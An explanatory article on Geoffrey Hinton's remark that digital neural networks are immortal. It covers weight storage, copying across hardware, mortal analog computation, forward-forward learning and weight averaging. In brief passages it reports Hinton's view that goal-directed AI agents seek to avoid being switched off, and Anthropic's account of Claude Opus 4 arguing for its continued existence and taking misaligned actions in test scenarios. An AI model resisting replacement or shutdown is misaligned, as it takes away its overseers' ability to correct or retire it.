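# Geoffrey Hinton's remark that digital immortality is "not for us"

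## What Hinton said, and where he said it

On 3 May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that people had worked out how to build immortal beings. He meant artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown's report for MIT's business school, quotes the end of the remark as "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us." A neural network stores what it has learned as a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has kept the list can run the network on a new machine after the old one breaks, whereas what a person has learned is lost when the brain dies. Hinton's joke rests on this difference, and he has repeated the joke in various forms since.

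Hinton, who is British-Canadian, studied psychology at Cambridge and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. King's E-Lab's *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI, Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) recounts that he then spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of that time. Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) says that most researchers found them mildly interesting at best. Faster computers and the abundance of data on the internet changed that. Google bought Hinton's three-person company for $44 million in 2013, and he worked there for ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel of computer science, and MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) lists the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics among his honours.

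The New York Times reported on Monday 1 May 2023 that Hinton was leaving Google. Two days later, at the conference, he explained why. One reason was his age. He was 75 and forgot to do things when he programmed. Another was that he had changed his mind about computer models. He had long assumed that they were worse than the brain, and that improving them was a way of finding out how the brain worked. Over the previous few months he had come to think that they learned differently from the brain, and perhaps better. The fullest text of what he said at the conference is Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, an automatic transcript with no speaker names and almost no punctuation.

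### Networks, weights and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how much activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. In June 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton described a weight as a count of votes. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he described a little bit of learning as a change from 2.4 votes to 2.5 in favour of another unit turning on.

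At the conference he explained the rest using the example of recognizing a bird. A picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, gives the network 30,000 numbers, from which it has to decide whether the picture shows a bird. The network's units sit in layers. A unit in the first layer might have large positive weights from one column of pixels and large negative weights from the column beside it, so that it responds only to an edge between bright and dark. A unit in the next layer might respond to two edges that meet at a fine angle (possibly a beak), and another to a ring of edges (possibly an eye or a knob on a fridge). A unit in the third layer might respond when the beak and the eye are in the right places for a head. A person could wire up the edge detector by hand but not the whole network, especially since the same middle layers also have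 to work for recognizing everything else.

The weights start out random, and the network learns them. When it is first shown a bird, it outputs something useless, such as a probability of 0.5 that this is a bird. The trainer wants to know which way to move each weight to raise the output to 0.501. One could nudge a single weight and watch what happens, but a big network has at least a billion weights, and each needs many changes. Backpropagation finds the answer for all of them at once. It uses calculus to work backwards through the layers from the gap between the output and the right answer, computing whether each unit should have been more or less active and, from that, how the weights leading into it should change. Then the trainer shows the network the next picture.

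Will Douglas Heaven, who interviewed Hinton at the conference, credited him and a couple of colleagues with developing backpropagation. Hinton corrected him, saying that many groups had discovered it. On *StarTalk* in February 2026, also transcribed by The Singju Post, he mentioned Paul Werbos at Harvard, the control theorists Bryson and Ho, and a master's student in Finland in the early 1970s. His own group contributed a demonstration in the 1980s that backpropagation could learn the meanings of words, using a tiny language model with 112 training examples.

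In the *StarTalk* conversation, Hinton also distinguished a network's code from its weights, which are often lumped together as the "program." People write the code that tells a network how to adjust its weights, and they can read and change it line by line. Training produces the weights. A large model has about a trillion of them, and by his account nobody quite knows how they work. Restoring a network after its computer is gone requires both the stored weights and a machine that can carry out the same instructions.

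### The remark in its setting

MIT Technology Review runs the conference, EmTech Digital, and Heaven is the magazine's senior editor for AI. Hinton spoke by video from his home, Courthouse News reported. When Heaven asked how his week was going, Hinton said the last ten minutes had been horrible because his computer had crashed and he had had to find and connect another one.

Hinton made the immortality remark at the end of an answer about extinction. Heaven had asked him for the worst case he thought conceivable. Hinton replied that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He said digital intelligence could not have evolved directly because it needs too much energy and too much careful manufacture, so biological intelligence had to come first and build it. Digital intelligence could then absorb everything people had ever written, and later start to get direct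 experience of the world and learn much faster. He said it might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not."

Then, with no pause in the transcript, came the good news, which was that people had figured out how to build immortal beings.

Brown's report closely matches the Coconote transcript here, but Brown's cuts change the remark's tone and meaning. Brown left out the words "the good news is", which removes most of the irony. In the transcript, Hinton makes a dark joke in which he offers his audience immortality as consolation for being replaced, then says it is not for them. In the MIT Sloan version, the remark reads as one more item in a list of alarming facts. Brown also used an ellipsis in place of Hinton's condition that someone must have "the weights stored in some medium", and kept only the second condition, a replacement machine that can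 run the same instructions. A reader of the shorter version could easily suppose that a digital intelligence survives the death of its hardware by its own nature, whereas Hinton's claim depends on somebody having kept a copy.

Heaven answered that Hinton might in a way be immortal, having invented much of the technology. Hinton did not take up this idea of immortality through one's work, the kind authors and composers have. Heaven added that all this made him want to run into the street and start unplugging computers. Hinton replied, "I'm afraid we can't do that," which was then likened to HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that politely refuses its crew's orders.

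Hinton twice described the obstacle to unplugging AI as political. He did not argue that unplugging would be pointless because anyone could start the system again elsewhere, though his immortality remark naturally suggests that argument. When Heaven asked why people should not just stop, he said that stopping might well be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because China would not stop if the United States did, and because companies compete as well as countries. He gave much the same answer later in 2023, when Rothman asked why people did not simply unplug AI. He said that the idea was not unreasonable but that it was not going to happen, "because of the way society is".

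### The version that names Ray Kurzweil

Some people know a version of the joke that mentions Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who hopes to live indefinitely. As far as an automatic transcript can establish, that version is genuine and comes from the same conversation. In the Coconote text, directly after "it's not for us", Hinton says that Kurzweil is very interested in being immortal, and that it would be "a very bad idea for old white men to be immortal". He then repeats the punchline, saying that we've got the immortality but, in the transcript's wording, "it's not for rain".

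"Rain" is almost certainly the transcription software's error for "Ray". No other word makes sense in the sentence, and the same transcript turns Yann LeCun into "yanlokan" and a bird's beak into "a buzzfeed". The attribution to Hinton is also an inference, but a safe one, because the lines continue his answer and Heaven then suggests that "maybe you will be". Brown stopped quoting at "not for us", which probably explains why the shorter version is better known. The magazine released the whole conversation as a special episode of its podcast *In Machines We Trust*, so readers can check the word against the recording.

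In the short version of the joke, "us" means human beings in general, and the point is technical. The longer version, which mentions Kurzweil, is also about who wants to live forever and whether they should, and Hinton was a white man of 75 when he told it.

Hinton returned to that second theme a year later, and people easily confuse the two remarks. *an appalling place* (2024), a blog post, reproduces the passage from The New York Times's article of 4 July 2024 about Kurzweil, who was then 76. The newspaper reported that Hinton was impressed by Kurzweil's prediction that machines would become smarter than people by the end of the decade, but less impressed by the idea that Kurzweil would live forever. He told the paper that "a world run by 200-year-old white men would be an appalling place". Hinton was objecting to human life extension, on the ground that the old and powerful would never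 leave, and his comment does not concern neural networks or stored weights. It repeats his aside of May 2023 almost exactly, but it does not depend on whether his claim about digital immortality is true.

### How the wording changed afterwards

Hinton gave a lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence" at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, three weeks after EmTech. The abstract, published in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), makes the same contrast but uses the word "mortal" and never "immortal". It applies "mortal" to computers that would learn by exploiting the quirks of their own hardware: "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge." Hinton says that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but that many copies of one model can run on different machines and pool what they learn. They can also use backpropagation,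 and he concludes that they are probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

The abstract for Hinton's lecture in Toronto on 27 October, in the University of Toronto's *Visionary Thinkers Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), follows the Cambridge text closely and adds that digital intelligences "are immortal and did not evolve", which "should make them less susceptible to religion and wars". Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, used the same sentence for a talk at MIT in November. In May immortality was the punchline, but here he uses it as a premise for a conclusion about the temperament of digital intelligences. He doesn't argue for that conclusion in the sentence, though presumably he thinks that fear of death feeds religion and that evolution bred people to fight.

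In Rothman's profile, from the same November, Hinton reverses the joke. He had spent his last years at Google on brain-like chips whose knowledge nobody could copy, and he said that with them "We'd give up on immortality." In literature, he said, you give up being a god for the woman you love, but here you would get something far more important, energy efficiency. In this version, immortality is an engineering option that takes more energy, and people could decline it. He was still describing the same bargain in 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture at Queen's University.

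The most careful of the short statements is the abstract for Hinton's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol in June 2025. It lists immortality as the first of two huge advantages that digital beings have over people. Hinton says they can survive the total destruction of their hardware "so long as the connection strengths are stored somewhere", a condition that Brown's ellipsis had removed. He adds drily that this may give them a different outlook on life. The same month, on *The Diary of a CEO*, he came close to the original phrasing when he said, in The Singju Post's transcript, "We've actually solved the problem of immortality, but it's only for digital things." He explained that if the hardware is destroyed, one can recreate the intelligence by building new hardware that executes the same instructions.

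In 2026 Hinton mostly made the point with a religious joke. At Queen's, according to Stellar Moments, he said that many churches claim they can do resurrection, "but we can actually do it", though again only for digital things. On *StarTalk* a month later, he said the Catholic Church is very interested in resurrection and believes "it happened at least once". He said the weights could be stored on a tape or in DNA. "Resurrection" is arguably a better word than "immortality", because a network whose computers are all gone does nothing until somebody runs it. Hinton had already spoken at EmTech of bringing such a network "to life again".

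The *StarTalk* version also answered a different sort of question. The host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, had asked whether an AI might write the greatest novel that no human ever wrote. Hinton thought that machines would certainly become more intelligent than people, but that they might need experiences like ours to make things with deep meaning for us, and they are not subject to death in the way that we are. He said, in The Singju Post's transcript, that nobody yet knows whether that matters for the great creative breakthroughs. In the same conversation he said that AI agents, given any goal, quickly work out that they need to keep existing to achieve it, so even the systems he calls immortal may try to avoid being switched off.

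## Why a digital network can be copied and a brain cannot

To bring a network back after its computers are gone, an engineer needs the file of weights, a description of the network (how many layers it has, how many units are in each, and what connects to what), the software that runs it, and a machine that can run that software. The description shows which connection each weight belongs to. The software does the arithmetic layer by layer and, for a chatbot, turns text into numbers and back. Once the engineer loads the weights into memory and starts the program, the network can answer questions again without relearning anything.

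The software includes details that are easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the standard template for one small Llama model puts the current date before the user's question. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between machines that otherwise agreed.

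The weights file is not especially large. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so for a model with a trillion weights:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

That fits on a hard drive sold for home computers. The figure is consistent with a measurement by Cooper and colleagues, who found that a model with 8 billion weights took up just under 16 gibibytes, or about 17 billion bytes. Size would become an obstacle only for far bigger networks. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate that just reading a network with 10¹⁸ weights into a computer at a terabit per second would take 90 days. At that speed, reading the 2 terabytes would take 16 seconds.

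Hinton's other condition is a machine that can run the same instructions. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, explains that every processor offers a fixed list of operations, called its instruction set, and that programs ultimately consist of items from that list. Chips that implement the same list can run the same program even if they differ in size, speed and internal design. The condition is looser than Hinton makes it sound, because programmers can translate software for a chip with a different instruction set. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and says it holds all three to "strict equivalence standards", as InfoQ (2025) reported. But the translation can go wrong. The program that turns code into machine instructions for Google's chips, called a compiler, had a bug that affected requests to one Claude model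 for almost two weeks.

### Whether the copy gives the same answers

By default, a language model moved to a different type of chip will often write something different. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and different chips add up a network's long sums in different orders. The differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two candidates are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

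Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve setups, varying the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and how many questions the system handled at once. They always selected the most probable token, so no randomness was deliberately added. With 16-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. Because the set is so small, a few changed answers shift the accuracy a lot. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that set disappeared.

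Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on at least one pair of GPUs. They then rewrote the main calculations so that every GPU added the numbers in the same order. This made the texts identical on all three GPUs in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still differed because of an exact tie at one token.

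The stored weights lose nothing when they are moved to different hardware, and engineers who want identical output can mostly get it. A model that stays on one type of hardware is more consistent, but not perfectly. On a single GPU, up to 25% of outputs changed just because different requests shared the machine.

### Mortal computation

Hinton described the alternative in section 9 of his 2022 paper "The Forward-Forward Algorithm". Computing has long rested on the principle, stated in the paper and quoted by Kleiner, that "the software should be separable from the hardware". Hinton proposed giving up this principle so that a network could learn from the quirks of its own hardware, an idea he later took to Cambridge. The network's weights would then be "only useful for that specific hardware instance", which makes the computation mortal.

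Hinton had in mind analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design that uses a grid of memristors, components whose electrical conductance an engineer can set. Each conductance serves as a weight, and each input is a voltage. The current through a memristor is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the grid does all of a layer's multiplications and additions at once, in the same place it stores the weights. A problem with this design is that no two memristors are quite alike.

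Suppose a connection should multiply its input by 2, but the component on device A is 10% too strong. Training on device A will settle on a setting of about 1.82, which produces a multiplier of 2. The same setting on device B, whose component is 10% too weak, produces about 1.64. With billions of such errors, which differ from one connection to the next, a copied network may be useless even if every setting was copied exactly.

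An early demonstration that a computation can be tied to its hardware used an evolved circuit rather than a neural network. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip with rewirable connections, testing every candidate on the physical chip. After thousands of generations, the circuit could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, parts of the circuit that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential, and Thompson expected it to work less well on another chip of the same model, or even elsewhere on the same chip. Although the chip was an ordinary digital product, the circuit was tied to it because the genetic algorithm could use its physical quirks.

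In recent experiments, the accuracy lost by copying trained weights to other hardware varied widely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, built small memristor systems to recognize spoken digits. They trained the output weights on one set of devices and used them unchanged on another, nominally identical set. Accuracy on the second set was 28.2%, 67.8% or 81.8%, depending on which set had supplied the weights (guessing would give about 10%). With a different type of memristor, copied weights scored 13.8%, compared with 88% for weights trained on the device itself. Hinton's phrase "only useful for that specific hardware instance" therefore fits the worst results but is too strong for the best ones.

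The same group also got round the problem by training one set of weights on signals from several device sets. Those weights scored 92.4% on a device set not used in training. The method worked best when the new devices fell within the range of variation seen in training. Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, based on simulations of chips that compute with light. Their analysis also shows that the more closely the settings compensate for one chip's errors, the worse they can be expected to do on other chips. A designer therefore has to give up some performance on one device to get weights that work better on others.

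Ulmann and colleagues note that analog weights may also drift during operation, so the network needs periodic retraining or recalibration.

### A formal definition, and the case of the brain

Kleiner turns Hinton's idea into a definition. A computation is immortal if one can build it from some class of reference computations, such as the operations in an instruction set, by ordering them and feeding the results of some into others. Otherwise it is mortal. Any system that can perform an immortal computation must therefore also be able to perform its reference computations.

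From this Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation and some conscious animal cannot run programs, then consciousness is a mortal computation. Kleiner seems to infer too quickly that something that cannot be programmed also cannot perform the basic operations. A chip with one program permanently wired into it performs those operations, although nobody can reprogram it.

Mortal computation is defined only by what it is not, and Kleiner allows two readings of Hinton's paper. Either a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no programmer knows, or it goes beyond what standard digital computers do. The mathematics favors the first reading. In the review by Ulmann and colleagues, Bournez explains that idealized analog machines can outdo digital ones only if they have unlimited precision and no noise. If the result must survive small disturbances, the two can compute exactly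 the same things. Knowledge is therefore tied to an analog device because nobody has an accurate enough description of the device.

A brain cannot be copied because nobody can read out the strengths of all the synapses, the connections between brain cells, in a living brain. Even if somebody could, the numbers would fit only the particular cells and wiring that had produced them. Storing the numbers would be feasible. Wright and colleagues put the number of synapses at about 10¹⁴, so at two bytes each, their strengths would fill some 200 terabytes, which a set of hard drives could hold.

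If the only problem is ignorance of the device, better measurement might solve it. In *Hinton*, the blogger the gears to ascension (2023) objected that one could scan a mortal chip with the equipment used to examine processors, then train the replacement to imitate the original's outputs, but conceded that the copy would be inexact. The suggestion is untested, but it shows that "mortal" here means that no copy is both exact and easy to make, which is a weaker claim than that nothing could ever be saved.

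### What giving up copies would save

The reason to want mortal hardware is that it uses less energy. An ordinary computer keeps its weights in memory and has to move them to a processor. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) states that moving the data takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. A memristor grid avoids most of that movement. Hinton's 2022 paper, as quoted by Wright and colleagues, held that for a network with a trillion weights running on a few watts, "mortal computation may be the only option".

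It is uncertain how much energy an analog machine would save. Wright and colleagues estimate that networks built into glass or other analog materials could use between ten thousand and a hundred million times less energy per answer than today's digital hardware, but these are rough estimates for machines that do not exist at that scale. Ulmann and colleagues point out that in existing analog chips, converting signals between analog and digital form can use more energy than the analog computation itself.

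Some of the energy saving may also be possible without tying the network to one device. Wright and colleagues describe a chip from the startup Taalas that has the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model wired into it. It reportedly runs about ten times faster than a GPU on about a tenth of the power. Because the chip is digital, the weights still exist as an exact list, and the factory can produce the same network again. The gears to ascension argued in 2023 that the gain comes from computing where the weights are, which does not require every device to be unique. Hinton's trade-off does apply at the extreme, where components are so small or so cheap that nobody can make them alike, but the extra energy saved by using such components has not yet been shown.

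### Learning without backpropagation

Mortal hardware needs a learning method other than backpropagation, which requires an accurate account of the calculation the network has just done. On analog hardware, mismatches between components make the results wrong. In his Cambridge abstract, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Hinton therefore calls for an algorithm that can use analog properties "without having a good model of those properties". He proposed the forward-forward algorithm as a candidate.

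It replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, hence the name. One pass uses real ("positive") data, for example an image with its correct label. The other uses "negative" data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer has a score called its goodness, usually the sum of the squares of its units' activities. Ororbia and Mali (2023), in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, write the layer's estimate that the data are real as

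p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ zⱼ² − θ)))

where zⱼ is the activity of unit j and θ is a threshold. Training changes the layer's weights so that goodness rises above θ for positive data and falls below it for negative data. Each layer does this separately, and no error signal travels back from later layers. Before passing its activities on, a layer rescales them to a standard overall size, since otherwise the next layer could simply read off the goodness and learn nothing new. To classify an image, the user tries every possible label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

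Hinton's first forward-forward results were modest, with test errors of 1.37% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) compares these with a reproduction that had errors of 2.02% and 46.03%. According to Yousefiramandi (2026) in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, forward-forward methods have consistently done worse than backpropagation at classifying images, although later work has narrowed the gap.

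Later versions do far better. *HCL-FF* (2026) reports 91.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.09% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) even reports a slight lead over backpropagation on CIFAR-100, at 70.80% against 70.22%. That lead is weak evidence because it depends on how well the backpropagation baseline was trained. Yousefiramandi found that standard augmentation of the training images, such as cropping and flipping, alone moved backpropagation's accuracy by 6.4 points. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026), which used the same network and training recipe for both methods, still found backpropagation ahead by 2.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap was wider in *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026), at 63.52%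 against 70.70% for backpropagation.

These are image classifiers, far smaller than a language model with a trillion weights. Some of the newer variants, including Yousefiramandi's, also use backpropagation inside each block of layers, so they lose part of the method's advantage on hardware whose exact behavior is unknown. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) measured the method's energy use on ordinary digital machines at 4.1 to 6.3 times that of backpropagation.

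Ulmann and colleagues describe one alternative to forward-forward, called equilibrium propagation. An analog circuit settles once by itself and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to how the voltage across its own component differed between the two runs. Because the learning uses the circuit's real behavior, including its quirks, nobody has to model those quirks.

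### Whether intelligence needs a mortal body

Ororbia and Friston go further than Hinton and argue that general intelligence may require mortal computation. They base their case partly on energy and partly on theories that thinking arises from an organism's effort to survive. An organism has to maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and it gathers information to stay alive. On this view, a program that can move to another machine whenever its hardware fails lacks the pressure that shapes intelligent behavior in animals.

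They offer this as a framework, without an experiment comparing mortal and immortal systems. The large models that have advanced quickly since 2023 run on copyable weights, which is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence needs anything else. Behavior aimed at survival doesn't seem to require a mortal body either. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took "concerning misaligned" actions when it had no other option.

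### Who keeps the weights

Anthropic gives that behavior as one of its reasons for keeping old models. On 4 November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its other reasons are users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the possibility that the models' welfare matters, which it calls the most speculative. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

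Anthropic's promise covers the weights and a report on each retired model. It does not include the software or the chips, though Anthropic would need both to make past models available again, which it says it wants to be able to do. Weights saved in 2025 may be intact in 2060 and still take considerable work to run.

Storing a model's file is cheap, but keeping the model running costs more. Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in line with the number it serves. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not commit to doing the same for every later model, so most retired models will presumably stay in storage, recoverable but not running.

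A developer might also have a good reason to break such a promise. If a model turned out to be dangerous, deleting its weights could be the responsible choice, because stored weights can be stolen. The developer has that option only while it controls every copy. The Llama and Qwen models that Cooper and colleagues tested are free to download, so their survival no longer depends on the companies that made them.

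## How copying supports Hinton's case for digital superiority

Hinton's case for digital superiority starts from the fact that engineers can run one network on many machines. It ends, in the abstract for Hinton's MIT talk of November 2023, with the prediction that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us." The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can make exact copies of a digital network and run them on different hardware.
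2. The copies can learn from different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes.
3. People cannot do this. They have to teach one another through language, which is slow.
4. Backpropagation may pack more knowledge into each connection than the brain's way of learning does.
5. Digital intelligence can therefore acquire far more knowledge than people can, and may come to surpass them.

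The list does not include immortality. Copying makes both survival and sharing possible, but neither requires the other. A network with one running copy and a backup in a vault can survive a fire, but it learns no faster than that one copy can read. If a thousand copies pool what they learn and nobody saves the weights, they learn quickly, but a power cut that hit all of them would erase everything. Of the two, the University of Bristol abstract from June 2025 gives only sharing as a reason why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

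In practice, survival does help with sharing, because hardware keeps breaking. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each chip failed about once a year on average, so there was a failure about every 26 seconds. They divided the training among eight copies of the model, and a copy that had been offline for a long time could resume by fetching current weights from another copy. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a more conventional design.

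### Averaging the weight changes

Take a weight that has the value 0.50 in two identical copies of a network. Copy A reads one batch of text and copy B reads another. Backpropagation on A's text gives a change of +0.04 for this weight, and on B's text it gives −0.01. The average is

(0.04 − 0.01) / 2 = +0.015

so both copies move the weight to 0.515. The same procedure applies to every other weight, after which the copies are identical again, and B has gained something from text it never read. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton calling the process "Very democratic."

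There is a less exciting way to read the same arithmetic. If the copies average after every step, and each has read the same amount, the averaged change is what a single copy would have computed from both batches together:

½∇L_A(w) + ½∇L_B(w) = ∇[½L_A(w) + ½L_B(w)]

L_A(w) and L_B(w) are the errors on the two batches when the weights are w, and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction to move every weight. One copy could therefore learn everything that a thousand copies learn from the same batches, but it would take longer.

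Douillard and colleagues found much the same when they kept total computation fixed and raised the number of copies from 4 to 16 for parts of a training run. Training took 62% as long, and the average score on text tests barely changed, from 60.6 to 60.7.

Saving time matters a great deal because large language models train on so much data. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton told the podcast host Mounk that a human life lasts about two billion seconds, while a large language model trains on trillions of examples. At one example per second, a person would need more than 30,000 years to get through a single trillion.

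The copies don't have to merge after every step. In DiLoCo, the method that Douillard and colleagues extended, each copy trains alone for a set number of steps. The system then computes

Δ = (1/M) Σ (w_start − w_m)

where M is the number of copies, w_start is the set of weights they all began with, and w_m is what copy m ended up with. Subtracting Δ from w_start would simply give every copy the average of all the weights. DiLoCo gets better models by adding momentum, which means that each merge also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The 2026 version splits the weights into 24 fragments and merges one fragment per step. It is less democratic than Hinton's description, since a copy that has processed more text counts for more.

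### Why the copies have to match

Digital hardware is not enough to make averaging work. Consider a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and passes the result on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on 0. The output adds up what the hidden units pass on, after multiplying each by an outgoing weight. Networks A and B both return whatever number they receive:

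| Network | Incoming weights, units 1 and 2 | Outgoing weights, units 1 and 2 | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In network A, unit 1 handles positive numbers and unit 2 handles negative ones, while in network B the roles are reversed. Averaging the two networks sets every weight to zero, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

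An engineer who noticed the swap could relabel B's units and average safely. This is much harder with a big network. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings that all compute the same function, and two networks that started from different random weights may not have units that correspond at all. Hinton made a similar point about brains in a June 2025 interview. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain "wouldn't do me any good".

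Small mismatches between copies can add up as they learn. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, trained a small network at four simulated sites that exchanged updates through a hub. Rounding each update to 4 bits per weight let the sites' models drift out of step with the hub's. The error was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. The extra error disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites.

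*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a method that keeps copies only approximately in step. Language models of up to a billion weights trained with it did about as well, or nearly as well, as those trained with DiLoCo. So copies can differ a little if they start from the same weights and something keeps pulling them back together.

### Teaching by imitation

Networks A and B can still teach each other through distillation, a technique Hinton worked on at Google, because they give the same answers. A student network trains to imitate a teacher's outputs, using any arrangement of weights that produces them. The outputs can contain more than the right answer. Shown a picture of a bird, a teacher might assign a 90% probability to "bird", 9% to "airplane" and almost nothing to "teapot", and the student would learn that this bird looks a bit like an airplane.

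Human teaching works like distillation but conveys less information. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton says the listener tries to work out how to change the synapses in the brain "so you might have said that." The listener hears only one sentence, without the probabilities behind it. The abstract of the Cambridge lecture, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls education "a slow and painful process" for the same reason.

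Digital networks that are not copies of one another also have to use this slower route. Hinton told Mounk that the Chinese model DeepSeek may have benefited from distilling bigger models. Rival companies' chatbots lack the enormous advantage in sharing that copies of a single model have with each other.

### How big the advantage is

Hinton's figures for the advantage vary by a factor of a thousand. In the June 2025 interview he put a sentence at about 100 bits and conversation at perhaps 10 bits a second, while copies exchange trillions, so that digital systems are "billions of times better than us at sharing information", in The Singju Post's transcript. The University of Bristol abstract, from the same month, has "millions of times". In the passage that CEOInterviews quotes, a network with a trillion connections exchanges about a trillion bits. Dividing that by the size of a sentence gives

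10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10¹⁰ sentences

or ten billion sentences. At 10 bits a second, saying them all would take about 3,200 years.

Hinton's figure of a trillion bits for a trillion weights is one bit per weight, while Reddy's reference case uses 16. Five bits were enough on a small task trained to completion, and one bit did no harm in the early training of a 70-million-weight language model. Hinton's figure is therefore at the low end of what an exchange might need, although Reddy's results all come from simulated links, and the language model was still far from fully trained.

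Copies in different places don't necessarily exchange trillions of bits a second, and they don't have to. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links that carried 2 to 5 billion bits a second. That is still 200 to 500 million times faster than Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second for speech.

Douillard and colleagues' method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training. Their 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text tests when nothing failed, against 70.1 for the conventional one, and the two methods remained comparable at 9 billion weights. This makes it easier to train a model across several sites, but it weakens the bandwidth comparison, because if engineers can leave out 99 of every 100 bits and get an equally good model, most of those bits were not knowledge. In Reddy's early-training runs,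 adding noise as strong as the update made no noticeable difference.

The text a copy reads also limits how much information its update can contain. A million sentences, at Hinton's figure of 100 bits each, hold 10⁸ bits. The copy's update may be 10¹² bits long, but it cannot hold more information about the text than the text does. Sending the sentences themselves would take ten thousand times fewer bits than sending the update.

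When one copy learns from a million sentences, the other copies receive what it learned without having to process the sentences themselves, whereas a person who receives a book still has to read it. Saved study time is probably a better measure of this advantage than bits per second, and by that measure the advantage is still very large.

### Learning from few examples

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, responded later in May 2023 to the lecture Hinton gave there. One of his objections was that models may learn less than people do from each interaction, in which case sharing what they learn makes up for a weakness.

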